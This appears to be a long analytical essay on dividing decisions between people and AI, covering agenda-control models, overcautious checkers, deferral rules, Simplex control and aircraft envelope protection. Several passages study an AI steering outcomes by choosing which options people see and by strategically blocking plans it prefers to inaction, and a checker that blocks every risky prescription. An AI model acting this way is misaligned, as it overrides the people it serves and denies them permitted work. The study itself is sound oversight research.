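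### Why proposing is the greater power

Political economy has a precise version of the claim that blocking is a lesser power than proposing. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest possible budget and needs voters' approval. The voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, spending reverts to a level set by law. The official therefore only has to offer a budget that a majority finds no worse than that level, even if the typical voter would prefer a different one.

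Romer and Rosenthal wrote about school budgets, not machines. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, applies the idea of "agenda control" to AI that has no vote but shapes which options people see. The following numbers illustrate the model and come from neither source.

Suppose a manager and an AI system are deciding how many of a company's warehouses to automate. None is automated yet, so inaction leaves the number at 0. The manager's ideal is 4 and the AI's is 10, perhaps because its maker trained it to favour fast delivery. Each side prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal and accepts any proposal that is no worse than inaction.

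If the AI proposes and the manager may only accept or reject, the AI can obtain 8. Eight is four away from the manager's ideal, and so is 0, so the manager has no reason to refuse and ends up no better off than with inaction. If the manager proposes, the result is 4, because the AI also prefers 4 to 0. The outcome changes with the number of warehouses that would be automated if the proposal failed:

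| Result of inaction | AI proposes, manager can veto | Manager proposes, AI can veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 8 |

The manager never does worse by proposing than by holding the veto. If the AI would propose an option that the manager would accept, the manager could propose that option instead, and the AI would accept it. The manager can often find a better option.

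The table also suggests a way to protect a human who holds only the veto. When inaction leaves 2 warehouses automated instead of 0, the AI can get only 6, because the manager has less to lose by refusing. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters can be better off if officials may levy some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal would no longer risk leaving them without schools. Until 1987, a failed vote in Oregon often left a school district with very little money. For the next three years, it left the district with at least the previous year's budget. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. In a hospital, the equivalent would be to make standard treatment the default when a doctor rejects an AI's plan, so that the doctor is not choosing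 between the plan and no treatment.

The result depends on the manager and the AI having different aims. If the AI's ideal were also 4, both designs would produce 4. The result also assumes that the manager can work out a good proposal alone. A doctor who would never have thought of the right diagnosis gains nothing from the power to propose, and the AI's knowledge goes unused if it can only block proposals.

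One compromise is for the AI to offer several options. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows that a proposer who is unsure what the other side will reject may do best by offering a wide range of options, and that the veto holder then often gets their first choice. But whoever selects the options keeps some power. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that an AI system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even where managers keep the formal right to sign off. Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023), in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, show that a proposer also benefits from controlling what the veto holder learns if their aims differ enough.

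So far the human has known what each proposal would do. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies a veto holder who often does not know. In its main example, an action worth *x* to the proposer is worth 2 − *x* to the veto holder, and *x* averages 1, so an action picked at random would benefit both on average. But the proposer sees several possible actions and can choose the one with the highest *x*. With three actions, the highest *x* averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, which leaves the veto holder a small average gain. With four, it averages about 2.08, so the veto holder would lose on average, and one who can never evaluate proposals should reject everything.

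If there are eight possible actions and a one-in-four chance that the veto holder can evaluate the proposal, the proposer is more careful and proposes something good for both sides in 84% of cases. Yet the veto holder approves only 34% of proposals, because the rest might be harmful and it has no way to know. Both sides would do better on average with an action chosen at random.

Ali and colleagues have legislatures and companies in mind. If their reasoning carries over to AI, a reviewer who cannot judge an AI's proposals must choose between being exploited and refusing good ideas. A person who makes the proposals avoids both problems, as long as the AI can only block them.

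### When a veto is strong

The third row of the table shows the limit of this argument, which is that a veto is strong when its holder prefers inaction. When inaction leaves the outcome at 5, the manager still wants 4, but the AI prefers 5 to 4 and vetoes the change. The AI gets the outcome it prefers of the two without proposing anything. Swapping the roles does not help, because the manager would veto any increase. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, too, the proposer can achieve nothing when the fallback is already at or above what the typical voter wants.

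Training a checker only to avoid harm from actions creates a serious problem. If it counts every overdose as a failure but does not count untreated infections, it scores best when nothing is prescribed, so it will block any prescription that carries a risk. The doctor can still propose risky drugs but can no longer treat anyone with them.

A checker can also gain power by refusing proposals it prefers to inaction. Ali and colleagues note that a veto holder who can commit to a rule in advance will reject some mutually beneficial proposals to get better ones. In the warehouse example, with inaction at 0, suppose the software blocks every plan for fewer than 7. The manager then has to choose between 7 and nothing, and picks 7 because it is closer to 4. The software has moved the result from 4 to 7 just by blocking. People may find it hard to stick to such a threat, but software with a fixed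 rule will block every time. Machine limits therefore leave the initiative with people only if they block little beyond what would be worse than doing nothing.

Blocking can do harm when action is urgent. A lane-keeping limit that stopped a driver from crossing a line would turn the swerve in Toyota's demonstration into a crash. The check in the earlier worked example was worth having only if an error did at least two and a half times as much harm as a false block. Delaying an acne prescription by a day does very little harm. In an emergency, a blocked treatment may do as much harm as a wrong one, in which case the same checker would do more harm than good.

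Supporters can reply that the designer should use a soft block, which people can override, or let the limit lapse in an emergency. That helps if people override the right blocks, but it gives up protection under the same haste and stress that justified the limit.

### The designers' blind spots

Like a fixed rule, a learned checker can miss dangers that its makers did not prepare it for. In the racing study, neither checker significantly reduced collisions between cars, although the gentler one reduced how often drivers left the track. Oh and colleagues suspect that their training method is partly responsible. They treated the opposing car as part of the environment rather than as a rival that might deliberately cause a crash, because a checker designed for worst-case opponents would never have let anyone overtake.

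The usual reply is that a gap in a checker does less damage than a gap in a proposer. If the checker misses a danger, the driver may still notice it, just as they might have without the checker, whereas a self-driving car that misses the danger may drive straight into it. This holds for missed errors, provided that people stay as careful as they would be without the checker.

The reply does not work for false blocks, because they would not happen without the checker. In the reverse of Pratt's example, a policeman waves a driver through a red light. Software that refuses to cross on red would overrule both the policeman and the driver. Narrow limits reduce this danger, and so does an override for situations that the driver can judge better than the software.

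Blind spots can concern values as well as facts. Park studied business advice from commercial models and from Meta's open model, Llama, which was tested before and after alignment, the training a maker uses to fit a model to values such as safety and honesty. After alignment, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The training also changed how it ranked the interests of groups such as customers and employees. A company that uses such a model can write better instructions, but it cannot undo the maker's training.

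Park's models gave advice and did not block anyone, so the results only suggest how a learned checker would behave. The same rigidity would matter more in a checker, because a manager can ignore advice but not a hard block. A fixed rule may also reflect a bad value judgement, but a manager can at least read the rule and argue against it.

### Do people lose skill behind a limit?

People who rely on a machine may become worse at the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured such a loss among clinicians. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before doctors there began to use AI that points out possible growths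 and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

This is a large drop for so short a time, but there are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains all of it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the criticisms: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. Another observational study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed doctors at a single centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Their detection rate without AI did not fall, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The two studies leave it uncertain whether AI that helps doctors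 search erodes their skill.

Supporters of machine limits also reply that a checker leaves people to do the work themselves, which maintains their skill. Experiments on reasoning support this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, while those who put in more effort of their own during that period improved more. The experimenters varied the cost of asking but let participants choose whether to ask, so weaker or less motivated people may simply have asked more often.

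*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by comparing people who had AI help with a control group who did not. In its reading experiment, all 168 participants had to solve the last three problems alone. Those who had AI help earlier solved 76% of these problems and gave up on more of them than the control group, which solved 89%. In both experiments the AI supplied answers or reasoning, which a pure checker does not do.

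The reply is weaker for a limit that corrects people's mistakes for them. Oh and colleagues warn that drivers who use their system for a long time may come to rely on it and fail to develop their own skills. If the car always slows in time, a driver who brakes too late has little reason to learn when to brake. Their system shows arrows on the screen whenever it changes an input, and they suggest adding a coach that prompts the driver before a correction is needed. A block that tells people what they did wrong and makes them try again should damage skill less than a silent correction, though none of these experiments compared the two.

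Loss of skill is a greater threat to human approval. A doctor who only reviews an AI's prescriptions gets less practice at writing them, and needs that practice to notice a bad one. Boudreaux warns that people who had handed over their decisions might no longer have the expertise to take them back. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) therefore recommend that organisations check whether they could still restore human decision-making, which means keeping people who know how to do the work.

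### Do people take more risks?

A driver who expects the car to prevent a skid may take corners faster. This response, called risk compensation, can cancel some or all of the safety a limit provides. Toyota's description of Guardian could encourage it, since Pratt promised that a driver on a winding course of cones would never hit one "no matter what input you give".

People would have to make many more errors with a good checker than without one to cancel its benefit. If they err in 2% of decisions and the checker catches 60% of the errors, 0.8% of decisions still go wrong. Their error rate would have to rise to 5% before as many errors got through as without the checker. If the checker caught 90% of errors, the rate would have to rise to 20%.

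But this calculation assumes that the checker catches the new errors as often as the old ones. If people take risks in situations that the limit does not cover, a much smaller increase in errors would cancel the benefit. In the first example, an increase from 2% to 3.2% would be enough if the checker caught none of the extra errors. A driver who goes faster through a village because they trust software to prevent skids is taking this kind of risk, since the software may not protect a child who steps off the pavement.

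The racing study allows only a limited answer. Failures fell among drivers with the gentler checker, even counting any extra risks they took once they noticed its help. But the researchers had told every driver in advance that AI might assist them, including those who got no help. If expecting help made people bolder, it would have done so in every group, so comparing the groups would not reveal it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to vary what drivers believe about the limit separately from whether it is on, and follow them long enough for habits to form.

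## The case for dividing the veto by task

Human approval and machine limits each give one side a veto over everything the other proposes. A third position is that neither side should have one, because error rates and the harm from wrongly blocking an action vary so much between tasks. There are three main ways to divide the veto. A rule can send each case to whichever side is more likely to get it right. The human and the AI can judge separately and refer disagreements to another person. Or a simple, verified controller can take over when a complex one gets close to a safety limit.

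### Sending each case to the better judge

In "learning to defer", a trained rule decides case by case whether the AI or a person should answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) as an improvement on systems that pass a case to a person whenever the model's confidence is low, because those systems ignore how good the person is. If a model is poor at spotting melanomas that lack pigment but a doctor is even worse, the model should answer even when its confidence is low.

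Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule that minimises errors when all errors are equally costly. For a case *x* with correct answer *y*, where the person would answer *m*, the rule sends the case to the person if

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* = *k* | *x*)

The left side is the person's chance of being right on this case. The right side is the probability of the most likely answer *k*, which is the AI's chance of being right if it estimates these probabilities correctly. The figures below, for an imaginary skin clinic, show the gain from using the rule.

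| Type of case | Share of cases | AI is right | Doctor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented moles | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Unpigmented growths | 10% | 70% | 60% |
| Rashes | 20% | 75% | 90% |

The AI alone would be right in 88.5% of cases and the doctor alone in 87%. If the AI handed the doctor every type of case that it gets right less than 80% of the time, the clinic would be right in 90.5% of cases. Under the rule above, the AI would also keep the unpigmented growths. Accuracy would rise to 91.5%, and the doctor would see 20% of the cases instead of 30%.

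Routing avoids a second review, but whoever gets the case decides it alone, with nobody to catch mistakes and without the other's evidence. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a model that works from vital signs and a doctor who has taken the patient's medical history. A model that received the history from the doctor could do better than either, though collecting it takes the doctor's time.

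The main difficulty is predicting whether the person or the AI will be wrong. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. A rule based on their average accuracy for the day would send them too many cases in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that also considers the person's recent record, and it beat standard routing in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. These tests used simulated experts, though some of the changes in their accuracy were copied from real annotators.

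Such a system learns whether a person was right only on cases it sent to them, and only if somebody later verifies the answer. Once it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence that she has recovered. The cases it sends also cause some of her tiredness. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) therefore models each case sent to a person as changing their accuracy on later ones, so the rule for assigning cases has to account for that later effect.

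An AI's reliability can also change during a job. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) describe how a coding agent that misreads a failing test may edit the wrong file, then misread the result of that edit. They examined 163 logged coding sessions and found that a model predicted errors better when given information about earlier errors in the same session. The analysis was exploratory and its error labels were provisional, but it suggests that a recent mistake is a useful signal for a person to step in. In their simulations, a policy that learned when to switch control did better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout, even after accounting for the burden of supervision and handovers.

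### Judging separately

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for combining human and AI judgements. A person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. At least one person has therefore backed every final answer.

Suppose each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. The method gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is and the second person is right too:

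*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*

With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.85, the method is right 91.2% of the time, better than either a person or the AI alone. The second person decides 29% of the cases. The method beats the AI alone only while *q*/(1 − *q*) is less than the square of *p*/(1 − *p*). If people are right 80% of the time, the AI does better by itself once its accuracy passes about 94%.

The errors in real data were not independent. In six datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting, the method was more accurate than a majority vote of three people but always less accurate than the AI alone. This was true even for predictions of criminal rearrest, where the AI was only slightly better than people. The method is therefore most useful where the law or public trust requires a person's agreement.

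Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested the method against ordinary AI advice, in which one person sees the AI's recommendation and accepts or rejects it. They reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos and news headlines. For each case, they took every pair of people who had judged it without AI help and worked out the answer the method would have given. The method was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. When the AI also explained its advice, the method still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from a study of fake hotel reviews in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

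The difference arose in the third or so of cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| In a disagreement | Advised person ends up right | Second person ends up right |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong | 80% | 47% |

The second person did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements. People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answers, which is the opposite of automation bias. But many had answered before they saw the advice and may have been reluctant to change their minds. A reviewer who sees the AI's proposal first, as happens when a human must approve it, may behave differently.

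The bottom row shows that when the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the second person sided with the AI more than half the time. This is a problem for anyone who wants a check on dangerous AI errors. If a wrong approval would do far more harm than a wrong refusal, a stubborn reviewer may be safer. The earlier paper's partial remedy is to have the AI approve an action only when it is very confident. In the extreme case, the AI never approves, and an action goes ahead only if both people approve it. This catches more errors but also wrongly blocks more actions.

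Consulting a second judge also takes time. Across the ten datasets, 20% to 49% of cases needed one, averaging about a third. At that rate, a gain of 4.45 points means between seven and eight second judgements for each error avoided. That is probably worth it to avoid missing a cancer, but not to avoid misclassifying a beer review. In an emergency, there may be no time to consult a second judge.

Hospitals could reserve their best doctors for the disputed cases. The least accurate people did 17 points better than with AI advice when the second person was among the most accurate third, but the method did slightly worse than advice when the second person was among the least accurate third. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because it sometimes used two people while the advised person always worked alone. The pairings were also made afterwards from existing answers, and a doctor who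 knows a case is disputed may judge it differently.

### When both sides make the same mistakes

In the earlier example, the AI was wrong in 15% of cases. If people's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the first person will disagree with 80% of the AI's mistakes. Now suppose people are wrong in every case where the AI is wrong, and in another 5% of cases. They are still right 80% of the time, but they agree with all of the AI's mistakes. Nobody calls in the second judge for those mistakes, so the method can be right at most 85% of the time, no better than the AI alone. This overlap in errors would also reduce the share of the AI's mistakes that the same person catches as a checker from 80% to none.

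*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much independent evidence can add. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. Because the disease is rare, one flag means only a 6.5% chance of having it. Two independent flags raise the chance to 83.1%. If the two always flag the same people because they read the same scan, the chance stays at 6.5%.

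People may still treat the second flag as fresh evidence, and so count the scan twice. Amin and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse for this kind of reason. In their own model, a person and an AI both estimate an unknown quantity from a common pool of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly could never do worse with the AI's estimate than without it. Someone who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

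1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ₀, τ_H and τ_A are the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, of the person's evidence and of the AI's. Higher precision means more reliable evidence. The first term is the error if the two sets of evidence really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Without the AI, the person's error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), while the AI's error alone is 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). With τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and an overlap of 60%, the errors are:

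| AI's precision | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.833 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.400 |

The weak AI makes the person slightly worse, because it adds little new information and the person counts the shared clues twice. An AI as good as the person helps. The strongest AI does better without the person. If the overlap is less than half, even a weak AI helps. If it is more than 75% with these numbers, the combination never beats the better of the two.

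The model is highly simplified, but it suggests that a case should go to either the person or the AI when both read the same evidence, and that combining their judgements is worth the effort when each has evidence the other lacks. Making the AI more accurate does not by itself reduce the overlap in evidence if the AI still draws on the same sources. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss.

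### The No Free Lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that comparing confidence can fail as a way for a person and an AI to share decisions, even if both judge their own reliability perfectly. Their theorem is about yes-or-no questions on which two or more parties each give a probability. Each party is calibrated, so that among the cases to which it gives 70%, the answer is yes in 70%. A fixed rule turns the probabilities into an answer, and every error counts the same. Any rule that is never less accurate than the *least* accurate party, whatever the situation, must always follow the same party. The only real exception is when another party is completely certain.

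Here is a made-up example with 35 patients:

| Patients | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Have the disease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

The doctor gives 30 patients a 90% chance of having the disease, and 27 of them have it. The doctor gives the other five a 40% chance, and two have it. So the doctor is calibrated, and so is the AI. Each alone is correct for 30 of the 35 patients. But if the clinic follows whichever is more confident, it gets only 27 right, because the more confident one is wrong in every disagreement. Averaging the two estimates also gets 27 right.

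Peng and colleagues show that confidence alone cannot guarantee that combining judgements will work, though they do not claim that it usually fails. They point to two conditions that make a guarantee possible: independence, on which majority votes rely, and data on how the parties' answers and the truth occur together, which learning to defer uses. For example, someone who had the table above could see that disagreement means no disease. An organisation that wants to divide decisions therefore has to collect cases in which it knows the person's answer, the AI's answer and the truth.

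The exception for certainty suggests another division, in which one party makes nearly all the decisions and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. A trained model's judgment rarely justifies complete certainty, but a fixed rule against a dose that no patient could survive comes much closer to justifying it.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers use a similar division for aircraft, robots and other machines whose best control software is too complicated to prove safe. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Simplex architecture works. An unverified advanced controller normally runs the machine, but control can switch to a simpler backup to keep the machine safe.

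Before each command takes effect, a monitor predicts what state it would lead to and checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from there. If it couldn't, the backup takes over instead. Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second towards a wall and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the drone covers 1 metre between checks, so the backup must take over once less than 11 metres remain. Until then, the advanced controller can fly the drone without restriction.

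The monitor only has to check whether the machine could recover from a command, not whether the command is wise. This is much easier, so engineers can often prove that the check works. The first checker in Oh and colleagues' racing study also intervened only when the safety margin had nearly run out, but it relied on a neural network's estimate of the margin instead of a proof.

The proof covers only the machine that the engineers modelled. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that physical damage can change how a system behaves, so that the original backup no longer works. A drone with a broken rotor may need far more than 10 metres to stop. Mehmood and colleagues show that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe, which lets engineers use more powerful backups.

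Simplex is harder to apply to medicine or office work because it requires a safe state to return to and a way to predict which actions would make that state unreachable. Doctors cannot calculate exactly how long a patient can stay on an experimental drug before standard treatment could no longer save them. The method suits decisions with clear physical limits much better than decisions about values.

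### Why an organisation might leave decisions to people

So far, people have tried equally hard whoever decides. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, drop this assumption. In their model, an organisation gives either an employee or an AI the final say over which project to pursue. The AI finds the organisation's best project with probability *E*. The employee learns what the projects are worth with probability *e*, which takes effort, and then prefers one that is worth only a fraction α as much to the organisation. If the party in charge finds nothing, it follows the other's recommendation. Taking the best project to be worth 1, the organisation can expect

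- *eα* + (1 − *e*)*E* if the employee decides
- *E* + (1 − *E*)*eα* if the AI decides

The employee works harder when in charge, because under the AI's authority their effort makes no difference whenever the AI has found an answer. Suppose *E* is 0.5 and α is 0.8. The employee's favourite option is worth 1 to them, the AI's choice is worth half that, and effort *e* reduces their payoff by *e*²/2. The employee then chooses *e* = 0.75 when in charge and 0.5 when not. The organisation's expected payoff is 0.725 if the employee decides and 0.70 if the AI does. If effort had stayed at 0.5 either way, leaving the decision to the employee would have yielded only 0.65, because the AI's choices are better for the organisation. In this example, the employee's extra effort more than makes up for that difference.

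Because employees put in less effort as the AI improves, the organisation may even prefer a less reliable AI. It may also prefer one that favours projects employees dislike, so that they work harder to avoid its recommendations. Athey and colleagues call this "antagonistic AI". However, the AI should decide if it is nearly perfect, or if α is no greater than *E*, meaning that employees' interests differ so much from the organisation's that no amount of effort would help.

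The argument is theoretical, and an organisation could try to motivate people with pay instead of authority. The argument also applies only where people can discover something useful by trying harder. But in the model, authority can depend on anything both sides can observe, so an organisation could leave people in charge of only the tasks where their effort matters most.

### Who controls the rule?

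Whoever writes the rule for dividing the veto has a great deal of power. In learning to defer, the trained system that answers questions usually also decides when to pass one to a person. A fault that makes the system overconfident can therefore keep it from passing cases on, and people may never see the ones it gets wrong. An organisation can guard against this by sending people a random sample of cases, whatever the system recommends. The sample would also show whether a tired reviewer has recovered.

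Some routing choices should not depend on accuracy alone. Madras and colleagues point out that if a doctor is biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should probably handle more of that group's cases. Those patients would then see a doctor less often because of the group they belong to. They might reasonably object even if their diagnoses improved, and a training procedure cannot resolve that objection.

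Santoro argues in his Modern War Institute essay that responsibility for a military AI system extends to everyone who designs, buys and deploys it. He would distinguish honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, as military law already does for soldiers. This helps decide whom to blame after a failure. A routing rule also needs a named person who can change it before a failure, because people's accuracy, the AI and the cases will all change after the rule is written.

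## Does a limit that pilots cannot override prevent more harm than it causes?

Aircraft have one of the longest records of machines limiting what skilled people may do. Since 1988, software on some airliners has blocked pilots' commands that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. This software has probably prevented many more deaths than it has caused, but it is much less clear that pilots must be unable to override it. Airliners that let pilots override the limits also have a good safety record, and so does the F-16 fighter's system, which has an override and the best-documented rescues. All of these systems use fixed rules, not learned models.

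### How envelope protection works

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. If the wing meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle, it stalls and loses much of its lift. If the aircraft flies too fast or pulls up too hard, its structure may fail. Envelope protection is software that keeps the aircraft inside these limits.

The software depends on fly-by-wire controls. In older airliners, cables and hydraulics connect the pilot's controls to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces. The computers can carry out a pilot's command, reduce it or ignore it.

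Airbus introduced protections for all the critical limits on the A320 in 1988 and has made them standard on its new aircraft since. In the normal operating mode, known as normal law, the software stops pilots from:

- flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack), which would stall the wing
- flying too fast
- pointing the nose too far up or down
- banking too steeply or rolling too quickly
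- loading the structure beyond a set limit, which on the A320 is 2.5 G, or two and a half times the aircraft's weight

Another protection adds engine thrust when the aircraft is getting too slow, so the software can veto pilots' commands and sometimes also acts without a command.

The load limit restricts pilots only at higher speeds, because a slower aircraft would stall before reaching 2.5 G. The most lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the speed, and at the stalling speed it just supports the aircraft's weight, or 1 G. Reaching 2.5 G therefore takes at least √2.5, or about 1.6, times the stalling speed.

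The software can enforce a limit only if it has reliable data on how the aircraft is flying. According to Airbus, normal law keeps working after any single failure, but certain combinations of failures remove some or all of the protections. If the speed sensors give conflicting readings, for example, the computers can switch to a mode called alternate law, which has no hard protection against stalling. In a still more basic mode, direct law, the stick controls the surfaces directly.

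Air France Flight 447 lost its protections this way over the Atlantic in 2009. According to the French investigators' final report (2012), ice blocked the A330's speed sensors and the computers switched to alternate law. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. In normal law, the software would have prevented the stall. The crew lost the protection just when they were most confused, and pilots who have always flown with it may have had little practice without it.

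Boeing chose soft limits for its fly-by-wire 777. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the US pilots' union, explains that the controls get heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, and the pilot sees and hears warnings. A pilot who pulls hard enough can still stall or overload the aircraft. The pilot can also use a guarded switch on the overhead panel to turn off the main flight computers and take direct control. Airbus pilots have no comparable switch. Hardware may partly explain the companies' different approaches, since unpublished research that Rogers mentions suggests that rising resistance works poorly on small controls like Airbus's sidestick.

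### Pilot error or designer error?

Rogers, an A320 pilot who chaired the union committee behind the report, argued that a hard limit can replace pilot error with designer error. In 1993 an A320 landed in Warsaw and skimmed over water on the runway. Its software allowed reverse thrust only when there was enough weight on both main wheels, so after touchdown the pilots couldn't use it until too little runway was left to stop. Shneiderman's example of a harmless limit was an interlock of this kind, which keeps pilots from reversing thrust in the air. Airbus later relaxed the conditions but did not add an override.

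The early F-16 had a similar problem. Its designers had not foreseen one type of stall, and the limits they set left pilots too little control to escape it. Until the makers added a manual override, pilots in that stall could only eject.

The union's most dramatic example was a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985. It fell from 40,000 to 9,000 feet in about two minutes (Evans, 1999, *Safety in Avionics*). The crew pulled about 5 G during the dive, which tore off parts of the tail, but they regained control and landed in San Francisco. Rogers argued that a pilot facing a crash should be free to risk damaging the aircraft.

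A rough calculation shows how much the extra load can matter. If the speed *V* stays constant, an aircraft diving at an angle γ that pulls *n* G loses this much height before it levels out:

*h* = (*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second and a dive angle of 30 degrees, the aircraft loses about 350 metres of height while pulling out at 2.5 G and about 190 metres at 3.8 G. Regulations require the structure to withstand about 3.8 G before it fails, so some pilots could use the load above 2.5 G to miss the ground by a wide margin. Rogers suggested that a lightly loaded A320 might withstand 4.9 G, but acknowledged that no engineering analysis supported that figure.

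Airbus's John Lauber told Evans that the aim was to keep aircraft out of such dives. The 747SP's autopilot had held altitude as the speed fell, until the aircraft went out of control. Lauber said an Airbus A340 would instead have descended to regain speed. He conceded that designers had probably failed to foresee some circumstances but thought that hard limits dealt with the accidents that killed the most people.

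The union's own flight tests gave Lauber some support. Its pilots practised escaping from terrain in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777, and found no distinct advantage in the 777's soft limits. In the A330, they reached the intended manoeuvre sooner and more consistently, because they could pull the stick all the way back without fear of stalling or overloading the aircraft. They needed no special training for this. The test team still preferred soft limits, in case a pilot needed the aircraft's full performance in an unforeseen situation, but called that preference subjective.

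Rogers therefore proposed hard limits with an override, such as a sidestick button that would allow an extra half-G with each press. Lauber objected that the extra half-G could turn the start of a stall into a full stall, and that there were no data for training pilots to use the button. His objection is a serious one, because an override helps only if pilots use it much more often when the limit is wrong to block them than when it is right. Emergencies that require more than 2.5 G are so rare that nobody has measured whether pilots would do this.

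The case for an override is much stronger when a limit does not protect the aircraft. At least one airline capped the thrust of its A319s at 22,000 pounds per engine, although regulators had certified them for 23,500. Rogers says such caps save fuel and reduce engine wear. But the pilots could not use the remaining thrust even in wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can push an aircraft into the ground. In simulated wind shear after take-off, an A320 lost 395 feet on average with roughly 10% more thrust, and 495 feet without it. McDonnell Douglas let MD-90 pilots get emergency thrust by pushing the throttles through a bar, which they would not do by accident in normal use.

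### What the accident rates can tell us

Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* compares jets with envelope protection, which it calls the fourth generation, with the previous generation. The fourth generation's rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91% lower, and its rate of loss-of-control accidents that destroy the aircraft is 89% lower. Fourth-generation jets had flown more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025. They had no fatal loss-of-control accident in the decade before that date, though the Air France crash happened earlier.

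These differences are large and cover a great many flights. Envelope protection very likely explains part of them, because it directly prevents the stalls and extreme angles that lead to many such accidents. But for several reasons we can't tell from the figures how much it explains, and they provide almost no evidence about hard limits in particular.

The fourth generation includes aircraft with soft limits, which pilots can override. Airbus lists the Boeing 777 and 787 among the other aircraft with envelope protection. The combined figure could be the same even if soft limits worked as well as hard ones, or better.

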